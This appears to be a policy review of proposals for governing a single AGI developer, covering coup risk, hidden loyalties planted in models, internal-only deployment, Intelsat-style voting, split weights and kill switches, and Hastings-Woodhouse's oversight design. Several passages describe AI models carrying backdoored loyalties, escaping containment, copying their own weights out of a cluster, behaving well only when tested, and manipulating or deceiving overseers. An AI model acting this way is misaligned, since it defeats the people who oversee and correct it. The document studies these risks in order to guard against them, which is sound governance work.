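A government project makes it easier to build AI that is openly loyal to a leader, because no outside company can refuse to train it. In February 2026 Hegseth had to argue with a supplier over the use of AI in autonomous weapons. If his own department had run the project, he could have given an order instead. Nothing suggests that he was planning a coup, but a future leader who was planning one could use the same short chain of command.

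A project with no rivals can also more easily reserve its best models for insiders, giving security as the reason. Forethought's note on merging the Western projects adds that a single president has limited attention, so if there were several companies, each would have to remain somewhat independent of the White House.

Government control has a mixed effect on the risk of hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI developers are the most likely people to plant one. State vetting and security could make that harder for a private chief executive, which is a point in favour of government control. But the fewer independent experts there are, the less likely anyone is to find a planted loyalty. If the builder and the tester both report to the official who had it planted, testing offers little protection.

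#### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their models to refuse to help with a coup, even when the developer's own leaders ask. Auditors would search the models for hidden loyalties, and strong security would stop insiders from tampering with training. Developers would share their capabilities with several independent groups so that no small group had exclusive access.

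Davidson and colleagues propose that governments adopt rules against using official AI for partisan ends and against letting any one person direct enough military AI to carry out a coup. They also propose that the armed forces buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary, and to protect any central project against coups from the start.

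Using several suppliers could make a coup less likely to succeed. Suppose three independent companies each provide the AI for a third of a country's robotic forces, and each has a 5 percent chance of having built a hidden loyalty to someone into its AI. The chance that at least a third of the forces is compromised is about 14 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single supplier, whose hidden loyalty would compromise all the forces together. But if a coup needs two-thirds of the forces, at least two of the three suppliers must have built in hidden loyalties, and the chance of that is about 0.7 percent. It would be lower still if both had to be loyal to the same person.

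But if a third of the forces is enough to seize power, having three suppliers makes a coup more likely, unless the other two-thirds would fight back. The example also assumes that the companies are independent. If all three adapted the same base model, their systems could share a hidden loyalty.

A monopoly could also provide some of these benefits. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt a central project's models and sell access to them, publishing the project's risk analyses, and restricting its right to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. But it warns that such policies would be easier to reverse than competition. The government may only have to change a rule to stop sharing the project's models, whereas a company that stops selling good products loses its customers.

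### Whether the military needs to own the builder

The safety reasons for involving the military all concern services it can provide from outside the company, such as guarding data centres and testing the company's models for skills useful in war. Somebody has to inspect the company in case its chief executive plants a hidden loyalty in its models or attempts a coup, and an inspector independent of the builder is more likely to report what they find.

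Reliable supply is a better reason for ownership, because an army cannot depend on a weapon that its maker may withdraw. But once a model runs on the army's own computers, its maker may have no way to switch it off, as the evidence in the Anthropic case showed. The army can also sign long contracts, keep a second supplier and test for unexpected shutdowns. In an emergency, the government already has some legal power to make companies fill its orders first. These measures secure the use of an existing model, but they may not be enough to make a company train a new one for a purpose it rejects, so a government with only one capable supplier could still be unable to get the model it wants.

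Congress could deal with that case by passing a law that sets out who may compel a developer to do military work, for which purposes, and how quickly a court must review the order. Elected officials would have the final decision, as the government's supporters want, but the rule would be public and an outside party could object. This power would also be narrower than ownership, which lets officials direct all the developer's work without giving reasons each time.

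A government might still prefer to own the builder to keep a private company from becoming too powerful. If so, the Atomic Energy Commission is the better model. A civilian agency could own the laboratory while the armed forces remained its customer, with their own testers and a formal way to complain. This would protect against an ambitious general or chief executive. To protect against a president as well, some of the people able to refuse or inspect would have to be outside the executive branch, in Congress, the courts or independent companies.

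Companies can also lose their independence without a takeover. Anthropic could survive losing a $200 million agreement because it had other customers, but in February Hegseth put that business at risk too by telling every military contractor to stop dealing with the company. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. If a government can do that to any supplier that refuses its terms, most suppliers will accept them, and the government will have much of the control that ownership would bring. A developer with no other customers would be even weaker, because it would have no other income during a dispute.

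## Who may use and sell what a single developer builds

Civilians would want to use AGI too, and a developer with no competitors could refuse them, overcharge them, or sell them an older model while it kept the newest for itself. The safety arguments for a single developer are about training dangerous systems, so they give much less reason for the same organisation to write software for hospitals or sell subscriptions.

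### From pre-training to sale

Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but is unreliable at following instructions. Engineers then train it further with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This later training also teaches the model to refuse some requests.

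Testers check whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Product teams connect the model to tools and documents and test it for a particular job, such as summarising medical records. Finally, a company sells access, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send requests to a model on the seller's computers without getting a copy of the weights.

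A monopoly meant to stop others from creating dangerous systems has to cover pre-training above some level and any later training that adds dangerous abilities, but it doesn't have to cover products or sales. For example, a model with access to bank accounts could do harm, but regulators can write rules for that, as they do for other banking software, and still let many companies compete.

### The Pre-Training Project

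A comment on the forum version of Forethought's note about merging the Western projects proposes dividing the work between a single "Pre-Training Project" and more than five private companies. The project would pre-train models, test them for catastrophic risks, and do any later training those tasks required. The companies would adapt its models, build products, test them for particular uses, and compete to sell them. Only the project could increase the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used in pre-training, so it would face no pressure from Western rivals to hurry.

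The project would have to stay out of everything else:

- It could not adapt models for customers or build products. The companies would decide what to offer, so the project could not steer the technology towards uses that benefited itself.
- It could not sell to the public. Customers would choose among competing sellers, which is meant to prevent monopoly prices and huge profits.
- It could not lobby politicians or try to shape public opinion, so it would have fewer ways to turn superhuman AI into political influence.

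Close monitoring would enforce these bans. The commenter isn't sure that rules could limit the project's power this tightly, and calls for more work on the question.

The plan has another advantage over a complete merger. Hadshar and Davidson worry that a merger would leave few outsiders with the skill and the motive to expose misconduct. Under this plan, several companies would employ people who worked with the project's models every day, and those companies would lose customers if the models were faulty.

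### The models that stay inside

The proposal explicitly lets the project train AI agents to do AI research. These agents would probably be the strongest AI systems in the country, and nobody else would have anything comparable until the project released it. A director could misuse them without selling anything or hiring a lobbyist, for example by having them plan a political campaign or break into a rival's computers. The bans would help only if somebody noticed the misuse.

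AI companies already keep their best models to themselves for a while. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. Outside evaluators had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before release, though OpenAI may have used it internally for longer. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Even then, Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

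The gap between internal and public models persisted through 2026. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* used a chart from the evaluation group METR to compare Anthropic's models from late February to late September. The internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on a capability index. That figure alone doesn't show how much more useful they were for research.

By November, some employees doubted that the gap would ever close. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), these sources described unreleased systems that were far more capable than the public ones and sometimes impossible to contain, even during internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal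 use, sell narrower products, or stop training stronger ones.

A developer may gain more from using a model to speed up AI research than from selling it. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become reluctant to release such models in case they help competitors, so competition could widen the gap between the systems companies use internally and those they sell. This weakens Hadshar and Davidson's argument that a single project would have less reason than competing companies to sell its best systems.

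In the forum discussion of Forethought's note, one commenter used invented figures to suggest that competing companies might not sell their latest models. Suppose that launching a service costs $10 million, that a lone seller would make $100 million, and that competition would push prices down until nobody made a profit. Each company would then be better off if nobody sold the service than if everybody did. The commenter conceded that this was unlikely, since companies rarely pass up a profitable service.

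A monopolist would face no such pressure to sell its best models. One of the note's authors pointed out in the same discussion that a monopolist could raise money by selling weaker models at a large mark-up and use the strongest to entrench its position.

### How to limit private use

The Pre-Training Project's exception for research would be hard to police. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that existing rules don't clearly separate exempt "research" from regulated "deployment", so a company can rely on a system every day without being regulated. In a body whose whole purpose is research, almost any use could qualify for the exception. The same paper argues that internal use deserves attention even if every released product is safe, because that use determines which products exist later.

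*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies could also run internal models with fewer safety constraints than public ones, though it calls this speculative. Delaney and colleagues add that staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. A dishonest project employee could therefore have a model that was stronger than anyone else's and less likely to refuse.

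Disclosure would help outsiders notice if the project had a much better model, but it wouldn't let them use one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that developers report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, and what safety measures and governance apply. The public would get redacted summaries, while regulators and trusted third parties would get the details.

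Other proposals would narrow the gap directly. Brinton would let AI companies use only publicly released models for internal research. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) would require a developer to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the same research without requiring a release.

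If the Pre-Training Project followed Patel's rule, the companies would have each model for about three months before it could help build the next one. The rule might slow AI progress more than a brief halt to pre-training would. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, whereas Anthropic's six-week pre-training delay would set dangerous capabilities back by only days. These figures suggest that a government controlling only pre-training would miss much of what drives progress, although they compare a lasting rule with a single delay and so don't show that pre-training is unimportant.

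A release requirement is hardest to apply to the most dangerous models. If the project's own staff cannot contain a model, they shouldn't use it for AI research either, so Brinton's rule works in that case. With Mythos Preview, the main danger was what members of the public might do with it. Vetted staff could use such a model fairly safely, but forcing its release would help criminals. The project could instead give equal access to several vetted outside groups, such as a regulator, university researchers and some of the companies. That would reduce the project's private advantage without putting the model on sale.

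A government could also hold the project to Hadshar and Davidson's rule on selling the weights of weaker models, but the rule allows a large gap, tenfold in effective compute. If computing power for training grows four- to fivefold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year, so a tenfold gap amounts to ten or eleven months of progress. By comparison, the public waited about six months for GPT-4. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest requiring cheap API access to models close to the best, which would narrow the gap if the law defined "close" strictly.

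### Abilities added after pre-training

Even a project that followed every rule would not control every danger, because companies could add abilities to its models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised the score of DeepSeek-V3's base model on a difficult American mathematics competition from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. DeepSeek later said that turning the base model into its R1 reasoning model cost about $294,000, roughly a twentieth of the $5.6 million it reported for training DeepSeek-V3.

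Developers can use the same method wherever a computer can grade the results, including for tasks like breaking into a test network. A company that received a base model from the project could therefore make it much more dangerous at a small fraction of the original cost. With more than five companies competing to get the most out of the same base model, the race would partly move from pre-training to later training.

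The commenter partly addresses this by having the project assess the safety of later training methods. But the project can only test the methods it knows about, and a company might find a better one the following month. Somebody would have to retest each substantially improved model before it was sold. Governments could also limit later training, as the MIRI draft treaty does by capping further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP, though a cap would catch large training runs more reliably than methods that improve a model with little compute.

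Under Forethought's plan for an Intelsat for AGI, outside companies could train models above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and overseers verified that the training did not give a model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. This addresses the danger more directly than a limit on pre-training alone, but governments would have to count a model's original pre-training towards the threshold. Otherwise a company could give an existing model the forbidden ability with a little further training and never need approval.

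A developer could also let customers adapt a model on the developer's own computers. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI developer, offers something like this on a small scale. It promotes its Inkling model as a good base for customisation, and customers can train the model further on its Tinker platform. Anyone can also download the weights. Willison notes that the company itself says Inkling is not a frontier model. The example shows that pre-training and adaptation can be separate businesses, but not that separating them would be safe for a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

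### Several sellers with one supplier

Competition among sellers would not by itself keep prices low. Suppose a hospital would pay up to $100 to have an AI complete a task, and a seller spends $10 on running the model. If the project supplies the model for free, competition should push the price down towards $10. If the project charges every seller $80 per task, none of them can charge less than $90 without losing money. The hospital would then pay almost as much as it would to a monopoly, and most of the money would go to the project. The ban on selling to the public would therefore need to be paired with a cap on what the project charges companies.

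The project could also favour one company by giving it new models early, or punish another for criticising the project by giving it new models late. Equal terms for all the companies would help, but somebody outside the project would have to enforce them, because the companies would have no other developer to buy from.

The companies' independence would depend on whether they held the model's weights. A company with its own copy could keep selling the model after a dispute with the project, although it would gradually fall behind. But if the project sent the weights to six companies, they could be stolen from seven places. If the project kept the weights and let companies adapt and run the models on its computers, theft would be harder, and the project could inspect any dangerous later training. But it could also see what each company was building and cut off a company's access overnight.

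Forethought warns that a government could reverse market rules more easily than it could reverse competition. The warning is especially relevant to API access, which a government could end with an order to the project, whereas it would have to recover delivered weights from every company that had them. The companies would also become less able to compete again, because after several years without pre-training frontier models they might lack the specialists and data centres to resume, even if the law allowed it.

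### Access under MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI

MAGIC would at first share scientific results instead of access to a powerful model. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its researchers to begin with narrow systems for particular problems, such as curing cancer. After checking that a result posed no safety risk, MAGIC could share it with all its members at almost no extra cost.

Sharing results is much safer than releasing weights, and a laboratory can't withdraw a published cure. But the laboratory's researchers would choose which problems to work on. A country that cared more about a crop disease than about cancer could ask them for help, but with access to a general-purpose model it could start working on the disease itself.

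Forethought's plan offers countries more direct access. A non-member in good standing could buy API access to the models the project had chosen to offer, and could trade in products developed with AI. Good standing would require avoiding unauthorised frontier training and cyberattacks or other aggression against members. Countries that broke these rules would lose all AI-related trade. Deploying a model, releasing its weights and letting private companies commercialise it would each need a special majority, so the project could allow competing sellers but would not have to.

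In this plan, the project can enforce the ban on rival developers by withdrawing access to its models, which gives it a safety reason to keep that power. This power would grow as customers came to rely on the models. A country that ran its hospitals and tax offices on them might give in to demands unrelated to AI safety, particularly since the project's members would decide whether the country was in good standing. The treaty could reduce this danger by listing the only grounds for cutting a country off, letting an independent court review the decision, and keeping essential services running until the court ruled.

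## Who holds the shares, votes and profits

Besides cheap access to AI, many plans offer countries outside the project a share of the profits, and some offer votes, usually through the same body that would build AGI.

One reason to share an AGI project's profits with other countries is to discourage them from resisting it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that countries that expect the first AGI project to end up governing the world are more likely to steal its model weights, cut corners on safety to compete, or bomb it. Countries that profit from the project would have more to lose by attacking it.

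A share of the profits can also compensate a country for giving up its own programme. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country could spend $300 billion on AGI for a 5 percent chance of earning $10 trillion. After subtracting the $300 billion, its average gain would be $200 billion. A guaranteed 2 percent share of a foreign project that earned $10 trillion would be worth the same. But dividends would not protect the country if the foreign project could disarm it, so Forethought would pair them with promises to respect other countries' sovereignty.

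Another argument is fairness. An AGI accident could harm people everywhere, but most countries have no realistic chance of building AGI and might get little of the profit.

These are good reasons to give other countries money or access, but not necessarily ownership of the developer. The satellite organisation Intelsat gave its members all three.

### How Intelsat worked

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite communications network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that it chose a joint one because it wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and because it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat). Telecommunications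 carriers owned half of its shares and the public owned the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

Two years later the United States and a group of mostly allied countries set up Intelsat under an interim agreement, whose full text is in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Under the preamble, every state was to have access to the satellites, and those that wished to invest could also help design, run and own them. Investors had one vote for each percentage point they owned. Comsat held the American share of 61 percent, Britain had 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany had 6.1 percent each.

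Comsat, the largest shareholder, also managed the system. It drew up the budgets and selected the contractors, so it was spending the other members' money as well as its own. To limit this conflict of interest, the agreement set a higher voting threshold for fourteen kinds of decision, including Comsat's management fee and contracts above $500,000. Each needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest shareholder held. Comsat could block any of these decisions, since the other members had only 39 votes between them, but it could not pass one alone. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 votes, so Comsat also needed the support of at least one European country.

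If members had not agreed on certain urgent matters after sixty days, the margin dropped to 8.5 votes, and Comsat could then go ahead with the support of only Canada, Australia and Japan. Forethought notes that in practice members made most decisions unanimously.

New members diluted existing members' shares, but the agreement capped the newcomers' combined share at 17 percent. Comsat's 61 percent share could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6 percent (83 percent of 61), so it would keep its majority for as long as the interim agreement lasted.

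The American negotiators got these terms partly by promising to renegotiate, and they expected to have less power afterwards. Under the definitive agreement, which took effect in 1973, Comsat handed over management to Intelsat by 1979. No member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, however large its investment. According to *Article IX*, a copy of the voting rules from the Japanese space agency JAXA, a substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors. The all-but-three rule ended the American veto, because the United States now needed at least three other governors to help it block a decision.

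The United States had also wanted Intelsat to have a worldwide monopoly. According to a document from the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, most European countries and Japan wanted to keep the option of regional systems so that their own electronics companies could get some of the business. The definitive agreement included a procedure for setting up such systems.

The monopoly eroded over the next three decades. In 1984 the United States decided to allow private American competitors, though it initially barred them from carrying ordinary telephone traffic to protect Intelsat. The main competition in telephone service came from fibre-optic cables, which served 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996, according to *Telecommunications* (1996), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

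GAO also found that many of Intelsat's shareholders were the same authorities that decided which satellite companies could operate in their countries. Competitors complained that some of these authorities charged prohibitively high fees or approved ground stations only if they used Intelsat's satellites. GAO did not check these complaints country by country, but the authorities had a clear conflict of interest. A government that regulated AI developers while owning part of an AGI project would have the same reason to keep out the project's rivals.

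After the Cold War, the United States had less to gain from using satellites to win over developing countries. Congress passed the *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2000) to promote competition and privatisation. Intelsat's members received shares in a private successor company on 18 July 2001, according to a note to the US Code on CustomsMobile. Developing countries had benefited partly because a superpower wanted their goodwill, and a country that led in AGI might stop needing that goodwill much sooner than the United States did.

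### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's plan keeps votes tied to investment. Its nine founding members would be five countries that already share intelligence with one another (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan is just as essential, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. He would encourage China to invest, but assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder.

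The founders would divide the equity as follows:

- The United States gets 52 percent.
- The other eight founders get 15 percent between them.
- Countries in good standing get 10 percent. They share half of this equally and half by population.
- Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but only countries get votes.

The United States would share the cost, secure its supply of chips, and more easily recruit researchers who dislike the idea of a purely American project. Its partners could also pressure it. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought concedes that such threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to act very differently if they believe AGI is close.

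The 10 percent set aside for countries in good standing would be worth a lot only if AGI were enormously profitable. Suppose 190 countries with a combined 8 billion people qualified and the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year. A country of 80 million people would get about $760 million, or less than $10 a person. A country of one million would get about $270 million, or $270 a person, because half of the money is split equally between countries. China would get about $9 billion, or 0.9 percent of the profits. That is unlikely to persuade China to abandon its own frontier models, so the offer's appeal would depend mainly on access, trade and the promise about sovereignty, or on China buying more shares.

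### Who could outvote whom

The United States has at least 52 percent of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone, since they need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States could therefore block any major decision, including a decision to enforce the rules against itself.

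If every share carried a vote, the United States would need about 14.7 more percentage points to reach two-thirds. The other founders together hold 15 points, so it would need almost all of their votes or some votes from other countries.

But companies that buy shares get no votes. If companies bought all of the 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or about 67.5 percent, just over two-thirds. Only the need for five other founders to agree would then restrain it.

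Companies and individuals would have to own at least 22 of the 23 percentage points, so countries could prevent this by together buying slightly more than one point. However, if unsold shares did not count, the United States might start out in the same position, before the project had sold any of the 23 percent.

The plan's draft treaty makes this more serious because it requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision and does not mention the founders' agreement. With 67.5 percent, the United States could deploy a model, declare a country out of good standing or amend the treaty without anyone else's support. The draft also lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for countries merely in good standing. If the 10 percent for those countries carried no votes either, the American share of the votes could be higher.

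| Shares that carry votes | US share of the votes | Two-thirds without help? |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52 of 100, or 52.0% | No |
| All except the 10 percent for countries in good standing | 52 of 90, or 57.8% | No |
| All except the 23 percent for sale | 52 of 77, or 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 52 of 67, or 77.6% | Yes |

The difference between the plan and the treaty may be a mistake in an unfinished draft. Adding the founders' requirement to the treaty would fix it, and so would the 1964 rule, which required votes beyond those of the largest shareholder for important decisions. Under that rule, Comsat always needed a partner for these decisions, however large its share.

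The draft treaty's list of major decisions also leaves out changes to the compute threshold, so the United States alone could apparently lower the limit on everyone else's training runs. Even the founders' requirement might be a weak check, since all eight other founders are close American partners and several rely on the United States for defence.

### Split weights and kill switches

Votes restrain the United States only if it obeys them, so MacAskill adds physical checks, including the split weights.

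The nine founders could split the key to the encrypted weights using Shamir's secret sharing, so that any six of them could recover it but five could learn nothing about it. The method relies on the fact that six points determine a polynomial curve of degree five, just as two points determine a straight line. The project would choose a curve that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and give each founder a different point on the curve. Six founders could then combine their points to reconstruct the curve and read off the key.

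Encrypting the weights so that six founders must unlock them protects a stored model better than one in use, because computers have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Once the founders had unlocked a model for everyday work, the people running a data centre might be able to copy it, unless special hardware stopped them. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States.

The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. If each could use them alone, New Zealand could shut down the whole project, and MacAskill thinks the United States might well refuse such terms. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

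Bostrom describes a more flexible switch. Each country regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold theirs to shut the project down. But a government that had already copied the weights to computers without such a switch could keep using them after a shutdown.

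Intelsat's members expected America's technological lead to shrink, so the other countries could accept an unequal interim agreement and wait for a better one. With AGI the lead might grow. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to give up influence. The draft treaty allows up to five years after AGI before permanent arrangements replace it, and by then the majority shareholder might not need its partners. Other countries would be safer settling the permanent voting rules while they can still withhold chips.

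MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it is more likely that AI systems improving their own software will have a fairly muted effect and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment.

### Open global investment

Bostrom's alternative, open global investment, would spread ownership of private AI companies around the world. He calls it "basically the status quo", since people can already buy shares in companies such as Alphabet. He would also encourage AGI companies to sell shares to foreign citizens, pension funds and governments, including those of rival powers, perhaps with a cap of 20 percent for any one country.

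Shares with different voting rights could let a country distribute the profits widely while leaving control to very few shareholders. In Bostrom's illustration, all shares earn profits, but each carries 1, 10 or 1,000 votes depending on its class. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the others might be reserved for founders or for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. If 1 percent of a company's shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1 percent would cast about 91 percent of the votes.

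Governments would keep responsibility for oversight. The US government would set safety standards for American companies, check compliance and stop training if necessary. Other governments could regulate AI products in their own countries and buy shares. Governments that wanted a single developer could license only one company, though Bostrom does not choose between one company and several.

This would be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation because it relies on existing company law and private money. By comparison, the American share of a $1 trillion training run under Intelsat for AGI would be about $580 billion if the paying members also covered the 10 percent they gave away.

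Bostrom also argues that his model would be more equal than a project owned by the US government. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so even a project that they all owned equally would score about 0.96. He estimates that global share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the richest 1 percent of people own almost half of the world's wealth. Poor people would depend on governments, charities or pension funds to buy shares for them.

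The most serious objection, which Forethought raises, is that corporate governance was not designed for political power. A chief executive with AGI might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it, and even a board that stayed in charge would answer to a few large shareholders. But Forethought also thinks a private company is less likely than a government project to become a de facto world government, because the company's home government starts out far stronger and can step in. Bostrom similarly sees an advantage in letting the company and the government check each other's power.

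The government might seize the company and leave foreign investors with nothing. Bostrom would make that harder with treaties, data centres abroad and public promises not to nationalise. He also expects politicians and business leaders who own shares to oppose a seizure. But owning shares would also give them a reason to oppose a long pause or an expensive safety rule, which could weaken oversight. Governments could reduce this risk by barring AI regulators from owning shares in the companies they regulate.

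Bostrom admits that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or officials stationed inside the company. He also concedes that other countries might see a foreign company as less legitimate than a joint project, and that the United States would collect most of the tax.

### Sharing profits without owning the developer

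Governments could share the benefits of AGI without a joint developer, through a treaty, a tax or public shareholdings. Under a treaty, poorer countries could receive a fixed share of the income in return for accepting limits on training. Intelsat for AGI would offer this to countries in good standing, even if they had not invested.

A tax on private developers could raise as much money for other countries as a shareholding. If the developers made $1 trillion in profit, a 10 percent tax would yield $100 billion, the same as a 10 percent shareholding if the developers paid out all their profits. The tax would also cover every developer, so governments would not need to favour one company to protect their income. They would still lose revenue if they ordered a pause, so the safety regulator's budget should not depend on the tax.

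A national or international fund could instead buy ordinary shares in several companies. This would give countries a direct claim on the profits, and spreading the investment would give them some protection if one company pulled far ahead. But the fund would have to buy before expected profits pushed up the share price, and poor countries could not afford to do this without help.

Voting shares give a country a say in how the developer uses AGI, which money alone cannot. A country that fears an attack has good reason to want that say, but it could also get a vote on deployment through a treaty body that owned no part of the developer. Shares without votes would not give it any say.

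A government that hosted the leading developer could undo any of these arrangements by repealing the tax, breaking the treaty or cancelling foreigners' shares. To deter this, other countries would need something to withhold in return, such as chipmaking machines or access to data centres on their soil. They could withhold these whether or not they owned part of the developer.

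## Oversight inside the project and oversight from outside

Partner governments can vote against a dangerous training run or withhold chips from it only if they hear about it in time. An engineer at the laboratory would probably be the first to notice the danger. Under some plans, the engineer's warning would go to a board within the project, while others would give an outside agency its own means of finding out.

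### A project that checks itself

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed design for oversight inside the project, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the US government has already centralised AGI development and takes no position on whether it should.

A civilian board of technical experts would hold the main power. Under an act of Congress, the project would need the board's approval to train a model at a new level of compute or to use a new model in its own research. Technical staff would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe) before and after pre-training, before internal use, and before the model got access to more systems or data. Each step would need a supermajority of the board.

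Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from two American nuclear agencies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can enter the government's weapons plants, but the Department of Energy may reject its advice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules, but mainly for commercial reactors. The AGI board would need the power to make binding rules, as the Commission does, for a project that the government itself runs.

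Two teams would work below the board. Internal auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. Risk monitors would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint and do nothing else, because people who also decide how to handle a risk may be tempted to adjust their estimate of it.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause. A government that founded the project to beat China would then have a strong motive to lower the board's standard.

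### From a warning to a halt

Suppose an engineer on the night shift sees that a half-trained model has been trying to copy its weights to a computer outside the training cluster. The table shows how the warning would move through Hastings-Woodhouse's design. Senior employees would take turns as the duty officer, who could stop a run on request.

| Stage | What should happen | Who could suppress the warning |
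|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The engineer finds the attempt in the logs and reports it | The engineer, out of doubt or fear; a manager who calls it a glitch |
| Halt | The duty officer stops the run | The duty officer, by refusing or stalling |
| First review, within about an hour | The engineer sends written reasons to the auditors and risk monitors | Either team, by judging the threat not credible |
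| Escalation, within several more hours | The board and a senior official of the executive branch receive the case | Whoever summarises the evidence; the official, by pressing for a quick restart |
| Restart or longer pause | Technical teams present a safety case and the board votes | The teams, by leaving out evidence; the board; a president who can replace its members |

The model could also hide the evidence by behaving well whenever it detected a test. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the duty officer away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people.

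The best feature of this design is that the halt comes before the review. The run stops once the engineer and the duty officer have acted, and the people above them decide only whether it stays stopped. In many organisations, nothing stops until a warning reaches someone senior. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 90 percent chance of passing a warning on or acting on it. A warning that must pass through five people would reach the top 59 percent of the time, while a halt that needs only the engineer and the duty officer would happen 81 percent of the time.

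Toyota gives its factory workers similar authority, letting anyone on a production line pull a cord to stop it. Briefly stopping a training run is also fairly cheap. If a $100 billion computing cluster lasts four years, an idle hour costs about $3 million, and one hour-long false alarm a week would waste about 0.6 percent of its time. Hastings-Woodhouse worries that somebody might use false alarms for sabotage, but thinks requiring senior approval for longer pauses would limit the damage.

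After the halt, managers could still dismiss the warning by fixing the symptom and declaring the problem solved. Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff to settle concerns at a low level where they can, but warns that a hasty patch can teach a model to deceive its overseers. An engineer who disagreed with the fix could use a dissent channel like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. A panel of three people, ideally from outside the engineer's chain of command, would hear the case. The engineer could stay anonymous by having someone else present it, and could appeal the panel's decision.

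An engineer might also go to an inspector general, who audits a government department and can receive whistleblower complaints. The Pentagon's inspector general sends findings to Congress twice a year through the defence secretary, so a warning could reach people outside the executive branch. But the law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous a model is. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

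The president has influence over most of these people. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, and that June he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One party may fill at most three of the five seats on the weapons-plant safety board. If the AGI board copied this limit and needed four votes to restart a run, the president's party could not restart it alone. But if two seats were empty and the vote requirement counted only sitting members, three loyal members would be enough. The law should therefore require four votes however many seats are empty.

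Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the risk of concentrated power from the scope of the design and would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible. The board could stop a model from escaping, but preventing a president from misusing a model that worked perfectly would be left to others.

### A laboratory with a separate inspectorate

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposed a laboratory and an outside inspectorate that would reinforce each other, an idea titled "IAEA and CERN for AI". The laboratory would do all frontier training. An International AI Agency would monitor computing around the world and supervise the laboratory as it shared its models. Only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import large numbers of AI chips. The Future of Life Institute recommended a $15,000 grant for the idea.

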